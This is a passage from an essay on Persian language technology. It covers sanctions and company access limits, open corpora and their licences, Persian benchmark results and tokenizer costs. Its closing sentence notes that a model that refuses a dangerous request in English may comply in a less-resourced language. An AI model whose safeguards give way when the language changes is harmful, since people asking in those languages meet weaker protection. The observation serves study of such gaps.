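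Company policy also affects access, alongside sanctions. OpenAI and Google are both American companies under the same law, yet only OpenAI lists Afghanistan. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) goes beyond a list of countries and bars companies more than 50 percent owned by firms headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. One of its reasons is distillation, or training one model on another's output, which is close to what an adaptation team does when it fills a Persian instruction set with a stronger model's answers. Anthropic gives China as its example and does not mention Iran.

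A VPN gets around a simple location check, but paying is harder. OpenAI blocks users who pay with methods from countries it does not support, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*.

The Iranian state has also helped people get around the restrictions. Gooya News' *اختلال دسترسی ایرانی‌ها به چت‌جی‌پی‌تی* ("Disruption to Iranians' access to ChatGPT", 2026) relays a report by the Iranian news agency Fars that the ChatGPT app began telling users in Iran on 20 October 2026 that their country was not supported. Until then, according to Fars, Iran's communications ministry had used technical workarounds in the network so that people could use the app normally. Fars adds that Gemini, Grok and Claude have been closed to Iranian users since their launch. A deputy minister, Behzad Akbari, estimates that the United States closes about 30 percent of the internet's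 main sites and services to Iranians, including cloud services and programming tools. He is a party to the dispute, and the figure depends on which sites count as main ones.

Bezhan's *Anthropic Disrupts Iran’s Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents* reports Anthropic's announcement that it had disrupted Iranian attempts to use its models against dissidents and ethnic minorities. Access restrictions probably hinder a student who wants help writing test questions more than they hinder determined state users, who can get around them, at least for a while.

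According to 2023 data that Payande summarizes, Iran's government also blocked 49 of 100 globally popular websites, and its filtering caught the sites of reputable universities and scientific journals. Users could not tell whether a page had failed because of Iranian filtering, foreign sanctions or a technical fault, so an Iranian researcher who can't open a dataset may not know why.

### Who makes the corpora and who keeps text private

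Only a few companies and countries are behind the large open corpora. Google made mC4 and MADLAD-400, Hugging Face made FineWeb2, and a mainly European consortium with public funding made the HPLT collections. Nearly all the text came from two American organisations, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The corpus makers' choices, such as the classifier confidence required to keep a page or whether to label Dari separately, affect every Persian corpus built on their work.

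But all of these groups published their corpora. A team in Tehran could take CulturaX and MADLAD-400 and clean them again by its own rules, as the Matina team did. Because many groups can use a corpus that only a few can make, this concentration does much less harm than step 4 implies.

Private text is a better example of what worried Sabouri and colleagues, and naab itself contains some. Only ASR Gooyesh Pardaz had access to its part until the company's chief executive, Mohammadreza Hosseinian, offered it to the project. If one speech-technology firm held 2.8 billion words, publishers, search engines and messaging services probably hold far more. Outsiders cannot measure how much Persian text is held privately, and the holders include both Iranian and foreign firms. These firms may not share their text because of privacy, commercial advantage or because no one has asked.

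### What downloadable models change

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the strongest evidence against step 4. Iranian groups have adapted models from Microsoft and Meta without those companies' help. Outside researchers have since tested two of the results, PersianMind and Dorna, so these are working systems that other people can run.

Iranians can adapt a company's open-weight model even if the company refuses them as customers. OpenAI does not support its API in Iran but has released the weights of GPT-OSS-20B. Google does not release Gemini's weights but publishes those of Gemma. Licence terms may still restrict who can use such a model, but a group that has downloaded the weights can keep working through a network shutdown or a change in policy. A good open-weight model can also write Persian answers for an instruction dataset, which partly makes up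 for the lost access to chatbots.

The ability to adapt large models can also become concentrated within a country. Persian-Phi relied on one Iranian company, PartAI, for both its GPUs and its test results. There is no sign of misconduct, and Persian-Phi might not exist without PartAI's help, but Sabouri and colleagues hoped to avoid this kind of dependence on a single firm.

### Dependence on Chinese models

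The strongest open-weight models in late 2026 come from Chinese companies, so an Iranian group no longer relies on American companies for a good starting point. Some Chinese models also cover Persian before any adaptation, as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did.

Any group with enough hardware can download a model and decide what further training to give it, where to run it and who may use it. The original developer has already decided how much Persian went into pre-training, how the tokenizer splits Persian words and which subjects the model avoids. Further training can change some of this, but a small group can't redo the pre-training. The developer also decides whether to publish the next model. Control over the developer's decisions is moving from American companies towards Chinese ones.

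Model size also limits the benefit. Some leading open models have around a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, such a model is a terabyte, which would take 19 days to download at 4.8 megabits a second. Holding it in memory would require more than 40 gaming cards like the two used to train Persian-Phi, which have 24 GB each. Most Iranian university groups will therefore work with smaller models, where American companies such as Google are still strong competitors. Google's Gemma 3, for example, was the best starting point that Soro's developers found for Tajik.

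Iran has also aligned with China on AI through diplomacy. Press TV's *Iran joins founding states of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Iran became a founding member of the Chinese-initiated World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026. Membership could eventually bring Iranian researchers training or computing time. So far it is a diplomatic commitment, and Iranian groups could already download Chinese models without it.

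### Announcements by the Iranian state

Iranian officials and state media present AI as a national priority. On 2 December 2026, President Masoud Pezeshkian argued that AI could help raise productivity, according to Press TV's *Pezeshkian urges practical deployment of AI to boost productivity* (2026), which also mentions an exhibition of national AI achievements. Such a speech shows what the government wants but doesn't provide anything developers can use to build AI.

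A more specific announcement came in November. Press TV's *Iranian researcher develops homegrown AI technology to understand Persian telephone conversations* (2026) reports that the system outperformed Google's speech recognition in comparative evaluations. The result is plausible because phone calls are noisy and informal, and a system developed with recordings of Persian calls would have an advantage over a general one. Other researchers can check the result only if the developers release the system or the recordings they tested it on.

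naab meets a different standard. Anyone can download it, count its words and complain about its faults, as the Matina team did. Public universities produced naab, PersianMind and Persian-Phi, so the Iranian state has probably done more for open Persian models by paying for universities than through the projects it advertises. The same state cut those universities off from most of the world's datasets and models for nearly four months of 2026.

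### How much the missing text explains

One way to separate a shortage of text from a shortage of hardware is to ask which a group would run out of first. At the rate used earlier, 2.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per GPU-hour, the number of tokens that one GPU-hour pays for is

tokens per GPU-hour = 2.0 × 10¹⁷ / (6 × parameters)

For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is about 4.2 million tokens per GPU-hour. Dividing a language's open text by this number gives the GPU-hours for one pass through it. Persian-Phi used 576 GPU-hours, and the last column shows how far the same amount would go. The results are rough because the token counts come from different tokenizers and two are estimated from word counts.

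| Language | Open text | GPU-hours for one pass | What 576 GPU-hours would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian Persian (HPLT v2) | 180–270 billion tokens | 43,000–65,000 | About 1 percent |
| Basque (HPLT 3.0) | 3.2 billion tokens | 770 | Three quarters |
| Amharic (HPLT v2) | 0.6 billion tokens | 140 | All of it, four times |

Hardware would limit a Persian group with this budget long before the supply of text did. If the higher estimate is right, even a group with a hundred times as much hardware could not finish one pass through the Persian text in HPLT v2. The same was true on a smaller scale in 2022, when the Persian NLP bundle probably already held enough text for such a project. naab saved small groups the work of gathering and cleaning text, but a lack of text was not what restricted adaptation to a few companies.

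The same two gaming cards would process all the Amharic text in HPLT v2 in three days. Step 4 therefore makes more sense for Amharic than for Farsi, the language it was written about. A company with private Amharic text, or the money to commission some, would have an advantage that its rivals could not match with more hardware.

A shortage of text explains even less about who can train a leading model than about who can adapt one. Training takes hundreds or thousands of times as much computing, and a laboratory in Tehran can get the same trillions of tokens of open English text as one in California when its internet connection works. The Fanar team in Qatar had public money, faced no American embargo and worked in Arabic, which has far more speakers than Persian, but still chose to adapt Google's Gemma 3. Switzerland did train its own open model, Apertus, on a public supercomputer.

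Unequal access to text explains only a small part of why few organizations can adapt large models to Persian, and the inequality is mostly in instruction data and private collections. An Iranian university adapting a model now would gain more from 10,000 GPU-hours than from another corpus the size of naab.

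## What makes a corpus open and what open science needs from it

The naab paper argues that open science suffers when only a few companies or countries can adapt language models. Whether it does depends a good deal on what those few publish. Google made the MADLAD-400 corpus and let anyone download it. PartAI, a much smaller Iranian company, has not published the training data for its Persian model Dorna2.

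People who call a corpus open may mean that anyone can download it for free, that its licence allows reuse, that its makers have documented where the text came from, that outsiders could rebuild it from published code, or that it will still be available in ten years. Few Persian resources have all five properties.

| Resource | Free to download | Licensed for reuse | Documented | Outsiders can rebuild it | Likely to last |
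|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORELEI Farsi pack | No | Yes, for buyers | Yes | Partly | Yes, except its Twitter posts |
| HPLT 3.0 | Yes | Only the metadata | Yes | In part, at great expense | Probably |
| ASR Gooyesh Pardaz's corpus, in naab | Yes | Doubtful | Barely | No | Yes, so far |
| naab-raw | Only a script | Only the script | Partly | While its links work | No longer loads normally |
| Dorna2 | Model but not data | Model but not data | No | No | Model only |

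The LORELEI Farsi pack has nearly everything an open corpus needs except free access. Tracey and colleagues supply a permanent identifier, documentation and software with it, and buyers sign an agreement that sets out what they may do with the data. The Linguistic Data Consortium sells the pack to members and other buyers. Sanctions make it difficult to pay an American organisation from Iran, so this Farsi corpus is probably easier to get in the United States than in Iran.

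### What a licence on a collection covers

Ali wrote the page about his old school, so any copyright in it is his. When the HPLT team extracts the text, it adds a language label, a quality score and other notes. The team can license those additions, but it can't give anyone permission to republish the text, because Ali never gave it that permission.

Oepen and colleagues claim no rights over the text in HPLT 3.0 and grant none. They release only the metadata and annotations under CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up all rights in a work, and leave users to check that their own use is legal where they live. When HPLT announced version 2.0, it was less precise and described the collections themselves as available under CC0. A developer who read only that announcement might think that 7.6 trillion words of other people's writing had entered the public domain.

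Sabouri and colleagues released naab under the MIT licence, a permissive licence written for software. It suits their cleaning script, but for the text it means only that the team won't object to reuse. It doesn't settle the rights of the people who wrote the pages.

The part of naab that came from ASR Gooyesh Pardaz was a private corpus of public text, which the company had collected from websites and social media. By letting the naab team publish it, the company gave up its claim to the collection. The people who wrote the 142 million paragraphs had no part in that decision. The release was still a gain for research, but outsiders can't repeat the collection because Sabouri and colleagues describe it in only three sentences, without naming the websites or giving the dates of the crawl.

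Copyright law often allows copying without permission. A 2019 European Union directive lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully read to analyse them by computer, and lets others do so unless the owner has opted out. But the directive covers only copying, not publishing the copies. A company that trains a model on Persian web pages and keeps the pages private may therefore face less legal risk than a university that publishes them. If so, copyright law encourages secrecy, a point that is missing from the naab argument.

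### Opt-outs and removal requests

Common Crawl obeys a site's robots.txt file when it fetches a page. For the older Internet Archive crawls in HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues applied these files afterwards, combining every version of a site's file that the archive had saved during a crawl, which typically lasted several years. If a school forum barred crawlers in 2015 and admitted them in 2016, and both years fell within one crawl, HPLT 3.0 would leave out the forum's pages from both years.

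This is a cautious reading of the rules, but it protects site owners better than writers. If Ali posts on a blogging service, the service decides what the file allows. A rule the owner adds after a crawl doesn't affect pages already collected. The HPLT team has set up a simple way for Ali to ask them to take down his page, but this won't remove it from copies others have already downloaded or undo the training of models on it.

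A post that was harmless when an Iranian wrote it may endanger its author years later, so these limits matter. Oepen and colleagues exclude pages where software detects leaked passwords or similar credentials. They only mark email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details, and expect developers to mask them before training. naab's list of permitted characters has no digits, so strict cleaning would remove phone numbers by accident, but not people's names.

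Removal requests also make a corpus harder to reproduce. If the HPLT team deletes a thousand pages, later researchers will train on slightly different text, and keeping the old version online would defeat the purpose of the deletion. In a corpus of trillions of words, losing a thousand pages will almost never change a result, so honouring such requests does little harm to research. Deletions would do more harm in a small collection, such as letters by a few dozen people.

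### Iran and international copyright

Most countries protect one another's writers through the Berne Convention, a treaty on literary and artistic works. Iran has belonged to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency that administers the treaty, since 2002, but as of August 2025 it was not a member of the Berne Union (WIPO, 2025). It does belong to the Paris Union, which deals with patents and trademarks. In November 2025 it joined two more treaties, which only cover how patents and trademarks are classified, according to *Iran joins two international patent and trademark classification pacts* (2025) by the London-based broadcaster Iran International. Neither treaty obliges Iran to protect foreign books or websites.

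The U.S. Copyright Office's June 2018 circular *International Copyright Relations of the United States* lists Iran as having no known copyright relations with the United States. Unless that has changed, a novel that an Iranian living in Iran first publishes in Tehran has no American copyright, and an American company could train a model on it without asking the author.

American copyright still protects some Persian text. Protection can depend on the writer's nationality or on where the work was first published, so a novel that the same writer first publishes in Germany would have American copyright. American law also protects unpublished writing, such as private letters, from any country. Web pages are harder to classify because American courts have disagreed about where a work posted online is first published.

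Afghanistan joined the Berne Union in 2018 but Iran is not a member, so a page from Kabul can have protection in the United States that a similar page from Tehran lacks. Language classifiers often confuse Dari with Iranian Persian, so a corpus's language labels don't reliably indicate the legal status of its pages. Ethiopia and Somalia are also outside the Berne Union, according to WIPO. Many writers of Amharic and Somali, the languages with the least open text in the comparisons so far, therefore have weak copyright protection abroad too.

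A 1970 Iranian law protects works first published in Iran, though Iran International calls enforcement minimal and mentions widespread piracy of books and software. In theory, a university in Tehran therefore has more reason than a company in California to ask permission before copying an Iranian blog.

### How datasets disappear

naab-raw, the uncleaned version that Sabouri and colleagues released alongside naab, doesn't contain the raw text. It is a program that fetches each part from wherever that part is stored. In October 2025, all the files of the Speech and Language Processing Lab's *naab-raw* came to 13.2 kilobytes, about as much as a few pages of English.

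Hugging Face's dataset library stopped running such programs in version 4.0, released in 2025, because they run a stranger's code on the user's computer, which is a security risk. The workaround suggested in *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, is to install an older version of the library. Even then, loading naab-raw depends on every address in its program continuing to work. naab itself is more likely to stay available because Hugging Face stores its text directly.

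The naab-raw corpus became hard to use without anyone having to delete anything. After its makers finished their paper, the software changed and nobody was responsible for updating the program.

Paid archives also have this problem when part of their material is stored elsewhere. Buyers of the LORELEI pack have to download its Twitter posts from Twitter themselves. The pack came out in January 2024, the year after Twitter (now X) ended free bulk access to posts. Buyers also can't get posts that their writers have deleted, which is good for the writers but means that buyers may end up with different corpora.

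### What outsiders can do with an open corpus

An open corpus lets other people check its makers' claims. In an early draft of naab's dataset page, Sabouri and colleagues reported that samples of the text contained biased opinions about race, religion and gender. They judged that only a small part of the informal text was biased and expected it not to affect a model. They kept it because it might help train programs to recognise hateful writing. The draft gives no figures, but because naab is open, anyone can download it and count the biased passages.

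Outsiders can also search an open corpus for test questions. If a model saw the questions and answers in training, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability, a problem researchers call contamination. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 200 of the questions were in its training data. If it got 190 of those right, it got 410 of the other 800, so it scored about 51 percent on new questions, compared with 60 percent overall.

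Persian test questions are at some risk of appearing in training data. Mortazavi and colleagues list PersianMMLU, which has 20,192 questions from Persian exams, and exam preparation sites may well have published many of them. FarsTail, the main Persian inference dataset, was built from 3,539 multiple-choice questions, with about three examples from each. A model might have learned an original question without seeing the FarsTail version, so a search of the training data should look for both.

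A researcher could split each exam question into eight-word sequences and search naab for them. The questions would first need exactly the same cleaning that Sabouri and colleagues applied to the corpus, because an Arabic *kaf* or a number in a question would otherwise prevent a match. The search is possible because the team published its cleaning script along with the text.

For most adapted models, researchers can search only part of the training data for test questions. Akhlaghi and colleagues describe the Persian text they used for Persian-Phi, but they started from Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, whose training data Microsoft has not released. That data could have included a Persian exam question or an English version of it, and the model's weights don't show what it was trained on. Apertus, the Swiss model, is a better starting point for this kind of research because its developers used openly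 available data and published the code that prepares it.

Outsiders can also repeat the work if they have the resources. Oepen and colleagues published all the software that produced HPLT 3.0, but the input was 7.2 petabytes of web archives, which would take about 22 months to download at one gigabit a second. The Internet Archive also gave its share of the crawls to the consortium, but others may not be able to get them. Access to these crawls matters more for Persian than for most languages, because the Internet Archive supplied more of the Persian in HPLT v2 than Common Crawl did.

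HPLT plans to release its text from before deduplication and filtering, which would make the work much easier to repeat. At the same speed, nearly 500 terabytes would take about 46 days. Persian made up a little over 1 percent of the words in version 2.0, so a group that wanted only the Persian part might need less than a day.

### Losses in Persian research

The 2026 University of Tehran review by Mortazavi and colleagues suggests that Persian research suffers from poor access. They report that links disappear, licences are left unspecified, processing scripts need obsolete software and related corpora may contain the same source text. They did not measure the extent of the problem or count how many of their 34 resources have each fault, but a researcher could find the dead links and missing licences in a few days.

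Some of the datasets at risk took a lot of work to build. The Persian Proposition Bank has 29,982 sentences in which people marked who did what to whom. The reviewers leave open whether it is still accessible, what file format it uses and what licence it has. Two collections annotated for grammatical structure are easier to find, but the reviewers warn that combining them carelessly could put the same material in both the training and the test data, which would make a program look better than it is.

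They propose a public registry of Persian datasets. Each entry would give the dataset's size, licence, version, permanent identifier, whether its download works and how much it overlaps with other resources. Where copyright prevents dataset makers from sharing the text, they should explain how to reconstruct it. A registry is easy to start, but somebody has to keep checking the links for years, and naab-raw shows how easily that work is neglected.

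Without the training data for the Persian model Dorna2, nobody outside PartAI can check why it accepts so many false descriptions of Iranian customs. Persian-Phi is better documented, but a group trying to repeat the experiment exactly might not be able to get Targoman, the source of most of the model's training text.

These losses don't fit step 5 very well. Except for Dorna2, they seem to result mainly from unclear licences and a lack of maintenance, often in academic projects. Having more Iranian groups that can adapt models would not fix a broken link unless one of them took responsibility for it.

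### The case for community control

Some communities object to open release itself. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked speakers of Māori to record themselves reading sentences, and collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition for Māori. It wrote its own licence for them rather than publishing them under an open one, and called it the Kaitiakitanga licence, after the Māori word for guardianship.

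Under this licence, Te Hiku looks after the recordings for the people who made them, without claiming to own them. Others must ask for access, and any benefit is supposed to flow back to Māori. The reasoning is that most Māori lack the money and equipment to profit from open data, so open release would mainly help large companies, which could then sell the language back to its speakers.

African researchers and lawyers have proposed licences with a similar aim. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, from the University of Pretoria, gives broad rights to users in Africa and other developing countries and asks users in richer countries for something in return. The Esethu licence, written for a collection of recordings in isiXhosa, a South African language, is meant to fund more data collection with money from outside users.

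The closest Persian example is Anjuman e Katib's *Anjuman-e-Katib Farsi/Persian Literature Corpus* (2025), which has just over a million tokens of novels, poems and other works, shared with their authors' approval. The licence allows only non-commercial use, and a further condition excludes organisations with revenue above $1 million. That condition would exclude Google, but probably also the University of Tehran, because almost any university has a budget above $1 million.

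Radio Farda's publisher has released its news archive on less restrictive terms. The archive, hosted by Mozilla Data Collective, covers 350,485 articles from January 2001 to March 2026. Anyone may use it non-commercially, but any adapted versions they share must carry the same licence. Both collections have a firmer legal basis than a web crawl because the writers or the publisher gave permission.

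Critics reply that restricted licences also shut out people with no power, such as a student in Peru who wants to compare Māori with Quechua. Te Hiku can grant the student access, but somebody has to read each request, and the student has to know whom to ask. A language that few outsiders can work on may also get fewer tools.

A licence on one collection also can't protect a whole language. Te Hiku kept control of its own recordings, but it could not stop OpenAI from training its Whisper speech recognition model, released in 2022, on more than a thousand hours of Māori audio found elsewhere.

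Who benefits most from open release therefore depends largely on whether a community has data that companies can't get elsewhere. Te Hiku's recordings came with matching text, which was rare for Māori. naab gave companies at most 2.9 billion words that they couldn't already download, while a student in Tehran gained a cleaned corpus of 15 billion. Releasing ordinary web text openly probably helps small groups more than large ones, but releasing a rare collection that only its makers could have gathered may not.

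### Who could speak for Persian

The idea of a guardian is hard to apply to Persian. Te Hiku serves a fairly small community with its own recognised institutions, while Persian is an official language in three countries and has millions of speakers elsewhere. The most obvious guardian in Iran would be the government that imposed the 2026 shutdowns. Exiled journalists and Iranians who criticise the government online would be unlikely to want it to decide who may use their writing.

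The objection applies more directly to other languages of Iran. According to the early draft of naab's dataset page, the informal part of the corpus includes some Turkish and Luri, which the draft calls under-represented. Like Māori, speakers of these languages live in a state that works mainly in another language, and their text became part of a corpus labelled only as Persian. The draft suggests that this text could help build a tokenizer for several varieties, but doesn't mention asking the speakers. The amounts are small, and much of the text may be stray social media posts, but anyone building a larger Luri corpus would need to answer the questions Te Hiku raised.

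Persian speakers in Iran have reason to complain about what they get in return for their data. American companies can train models on Iranian web pages, probably without needing permission, while American sanctions and company policies keep Iranians from buying access to many of those models. A Persian data licence would not change the sanctions. Companies do give something back when they release model weights that Iranians can download.

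Licences could be more useful for text that doesn't exist yet, such as requests and answers written by Persian speakers for instruction tuning, because the writers could agree on terms before anyone published their work. They might choose a share-alike licence, which lets anyone use the collection but requires people who publish a modified version to do so on the same terms. It is much less certain that such a licence would oblige a company to publish a model it trained on the collection.

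## What speakers lose when language technology is unequal

Speakers in Iran now probably lose more from being unable to reach the best language models than from those models' weaknesses in Persian. By late 2025, strong models answered Iranian engineering exams about as well in Persian as in English. In 2022 it was easy to believe that a shortage of open text left Persian speakers with worse technology, although Sabouri and colleagues did not take their argument for open science that far.

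### Four kinds of access

Suppose a woman in Shiraz wants help with a letter to her landlord. She may find no program that writes Persian, or find one that writes it badly or gets Iranian tenancy law wrong. A good program may exist that she can't access or afford. If the program she uses always makes her sound like a government office, she may have no way to get that changed.

Poor Persian and limited access don't always occur together. Persian-Phi is free to download, but a user would need a graphics card and someone to set it up, and other models now perform better. ChatGPT writes much better Persian, but its app no longer supports users in Iran.

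More open text can lead to more and better programs, but it can't unblock an address or make a foreign company accept an Iranian bank card. It gives speakers a say only indirectly, because a local group with its own corpus and model can change both when people complain. Consent gives a narrower say. The writers in Anjuman e Katib's literature corpus approved its release, but their approval gives them no influence over how a chatbot trained on their novels treats its users.

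### Persian test scores and their age

PersianMMLU has 20,192 four-choice questions in 38 subjects, taken from Iranian school tests and university entrance exams. When it came out in 2024, GPT-4 got about 50 percent right, compared with about 77 percent for Iranian students and about 25 percent for random guessing.

Cherakhloo, Abbasi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Persian*, tested 11 open models on PersianMMLU and other benchmarks. Google's Gemma 2 did best overall. It scored 76 percent in lower-secondary social studies, 36 percent in upper-secondary Persian literature and 21 percent in discrete mathematics, which is worse than guessing.

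The paper's overall averages, which range from 0.61 for Gemma 2 to 0.21 for Llama 3.2, deserve some suspicion because the 11 models rank in exactly the same order on seven of the tests, including question answering and coding. That rarely happens, and it doesn't happen on the paper's other tests.

*FarsEval-PKBETS* (Shamsfard, Saaberi and colleagues, 2025) was designed to be broader than exams. Its 4,000 questions include 2,300 multiple-choice questions, 500 short-answer questions and 1,200 that need a sentence or more. People wrote or collected all of them, and some depend on features of Persian. For example, فوت کرد can be *fowt kard* ("he died") or *fut kard* ("he blew"), because the vowels that tell them apart are not written. In one question, a model must work out whether a grandfather died or blew out his birthday candles to decide whether it is all right to stop visiting him.

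Of the three models tested, Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did best, giving fully correct answers to 47 percent of the questions. The table shows how much that share varied.

| Kind of question | Questions | Llama 3 70B, fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 100 | 70% |
| Relationships between words | 300 | 65% |
| General medicine | 150 | 57% |
| General knowledge about Iran | 400 | 49% |
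| Traditional and alternative medicine | 100 | 27% |
| Grammar, proverbs and letter sequences | 200 | 24% |
| Poems and lyrics | 50 | 16% |
| Emergency medicine | 50 | 14% |

The average score is less informative than it seems, because the team tried to choose questions that would be hard for Llama 3 70B. A low score is partly a result of that selection.

The emergency score is the most worrying, with 7 right answers out of 50 on subjects such as burns, poisoning and snakebite. Guessing alone would have got about nine of the 35 four-option multiple-choice questions right. The model may have done so much better on general medicine partly because it had seen some of the questions in training. Many of those came from websites and past medical exams, while healthcare workers supplied many of the emergency questions from tests that were not public. With only 50 emergency questions, some of the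 gap could also be chance.

Multiple-choice scores can also overstate a model's ability. When Shamsfard and colleagues asked a model to justify its choices on 100 questions, it failed to give a fully correct justification for a right choice in 43 percent of cases.

Short-answer tests can underrate a model by marking correct answers wrong. A model that answers نون (*nun*), the everyday word for bread, gets no credit from exact matching if the answer key has the formal نان (*nān*). In *TARAZ*, GPT-5 scored 73 percent on short-answer questions about Iranian culture with exact matching, and 86 percent with a softer method that standardizes spelling and numerals and then compares meanings. Claude Opus 4.1 led GPT-5 by six points with exact matching, but the two tied with the softer method. Softer matching can also accept a wrong answer that is close in meaning to the right one.

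### One exam in two languages

Asking language models the same questions in Persian and English helps show what Persian speakers lose by using Persian. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, did this with 433 questions from the 2024 and 2025 exams in electrical and computer engineering. One of them translated each question into English and the other checked the translation. They gave both versions to four models in October 2025.

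| Model | English | Persian | English lead | Right in only one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.6% | 79.2% | 1.4 points | 14.3% of questions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 78.3% | 0.2 points | 13.6% |
| Grok 4 | 73.0% | 70.4% | 2.5 points | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.1% | 71.4% | −0.2 points | 17.3% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. For every model except Grok 4, the data rule out a gap of more than five points in either direction. Figures, such as circuit diagrams, were a much bigger obstacle than Persian, lowering accuracy by 11 to 29 points depending on the model.

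Individual answers varied more between the two languages than the totals did. The models answered between a seventh and a fifth of the questions correctly in one language but not the other, and these were split about evenly between the two languages. Some of this variation may be random, because each model answered each version only once.

Engineering is also a subject where using Persian should matter least. The formulas were identical in both versions, and models can learn about circuits from a huge amount of English writing. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad used the models through Perplexity, a service that can search the web, and did not turn searching off. The models might have found published solutions more easily by searching for the original Persian wording than for the new English translation, which would hide a weakness in Persian. The result is good evidence that a Persian-speaking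 engineering student loses little by asking in Persian, but much weaker evidence about other uses, such as writing a condolence letter.

### Persian poetry explained from Toronto

Poetry is a good test of a model's Persian. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) explain in *GhazalBench* that Iranians often quote verses by poets such as Hafez and Saadi, or complete them from a few remembered words. Much of this poetry is hard for modern readers, and English text does little to help a model interpret an obscure couplet.

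Iran International's *Over 500 million Claude tokens help explain 1,000 years of Persian poetry* (November 2026) reports that an Iranian software engineer in Toronto used Anthropic's Claude to write modern Persian explanations of more than 1.6 million couplets, at about 310 tokens per couplet.

An earlier AI-generated note on the poetry website Ganjoor mistook the name Delaray for the word "dollar" and described a rise in the American currency. In Persian script, the first four letters of the name (دلارای) spell "dollar" (دلار), but a person who knew the poem was centuries old would not have made this mistake.

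Models have improved a good deal. Iran International reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each got 74 of 80 questions right, or about 93 percent, on a booklet from the Konkour, Iran's university entrance exam. On 30 questions about Persian literature, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 27 right. These questions differ from the literature questions on which Gemma 2 scored 36 percent, and the exam booklet could have been in the training data. Even so, the gap is too large for the choice of questions alone to explain.

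None of this lets people in Iran use Claude, which Anthropic does not offer there. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 500 million tokens would cost $5,000, but an engineer in Shiraz with the same idea and $5,000 couldn't legitimately buy them. If the explanations are on an open website, a reader in Shiraz can still benefit from them whenever the connection works, but she can't ask a follow-up question or ask about a poem that nobody abroad thought to include. The model's Persian was good enough for the whole project, and more open text would not have changed who could do it.

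### The price of a Persian sentence

Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, so a language whose words take more tokens costs more to use. In Oepen and colleagues' recount of web text, English averaged about 1.4 Gemma 3 tokens per word. At that rate, the seven-word sentence "Ali went to school with his friends" takes about 10 tokens. The Persian version takes 14 tokens with Persian-Phi's tokenizer and 30 with Llama 2's, so a Persian speaker would pay about 1.4 times as much as an English speaker with Persian-Phi's tokenizer and three times as much with Llama 2's. Current multilingual tokenizers are probably closer to Persian-Phi's.

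The same rates determine how much text a model can take in at once. The last column below assumes a limit of 128,000 tokens.

| Text | Tokenizer | Tokens per word | Words that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | 91,000 |
| Persian, the sentence about Ali | Persian-Phi | 2.3 | 55,000 |
| Finnish web pages | Gemma 3 | 2.9 | 44,000 |
| Armenian | Gemma 4 | 4.15 | 31,000 |
| Persian, the sentence about Ali | Llama 2 | 5.0 | 26,000 |
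| Armenian | Llama 3.1 | 12.2 | 10,500 |

A lawyer working in Armenian could give Llama 3.1 a contract of about 10,500 words at most, while one working in English could give it a whole book. A Finnish or Armenian word often expresses what takes two words in English, but this accounts for only part of the gap.

Suppose a charity runs a homework helper that handles a million questions a year, each needing 300 English words of question and answer. That is 420 million tokens, or $840 at $2 per million. The Persian version would cost about $1,180 with the good tokenizer and $2,520 with the bad one. A company would hardly notice the difference, but a volunteer project might. Persian speakers with a monthly subscription also reach its usage limit sooner. Their answers arrive more slowly too, because Persian needs more tokens and a model produces them at about the same speed in any language.

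### Other explanations for weak Persian

Mortazavi and colleagues warn against blaming every Persian error on missing labels. The same caution applies to missing text, because an error may also come from the tokenizer, the size of the model or the test itself.

A tokenizer depends partly on how much text is available in each language. Developers build its vocabulary from a sample of text, so a language with a small share of the sample gets few long pieces. But the developers choose the sample. Persian had billions of words online when Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, so a lack of Persian text doesn't explain why the model's vocabulary had no Persian piece longer than a single letter.

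Model size seems to matter more than extra Persian training, at least for the older models. Llama 3 70B had no special Persian training, yet it easily beat PersianMind and Dorna on FarsEval-PKBETS. Those two models had some Persian training but are about a tenth of its size.

Some low scores come from how models are tested. When Cherakhloo and colleagues asked models to label the names in Persian sentences without giving examples, Gemma 2 scored 0.08 out of 1 and Alibaba's Qwen2 scored 0.01. With a few worked examples, they scored 0.64 and 0.82. A few examples can't teach a model Persian, so the first scores were probably low because the models got the answer format wrong. The examples did not help every model, and one model's score fell from 0.13 to 0.01.

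The strongest rival explanation is transfer, in which a model uses in Persian what it has learned in English. A model that has learned how a transistor works from English pages needs only enough Persian to understand the question and pick an answer. If quality depended only on the amount of text, the engineering models should have done far worse in Persian, which has at most a thirtieth as much open web text as English.

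Models can't transfer knowledge from English when English pages don't contain it. *Taarof* is the Iranian etiquette of offering, refusing and insisting, under which a taxi driver may tell a passenger that the ride is free and still expect to be paid. *TARAZ* cites a test of *taarof* in which models did much better when researchers prompted them in Persian instead of English. DeepSeek V3 gained 32 points, GPT-4o 33 and Claude 3.5 about 25. What the models had learned about the custom was evidently tied to Persian, and presumably came from Persian text. For knowledge like this, a shortage of Persian text would leave speakers with a worse product.

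The kind of text matters, however. Another billion words of news would probably add little about *taarof*, while a few thousand ordinary conversations might add a lot.

For a language with much less text than Persian, missing text should explain more of the gap, but the developer still makes a difference. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B did much worse than Google's larger Gemma 3 model on Tajik tests run by Soro's developers, although both companies could have used the same Tajik web pages. The difference may be partly due to model size and partly due to how much of the available Tajik text each company used in training.

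Safety behaviour can also be weaker in less-resourced languages, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with it in a language that was less common in its training data.

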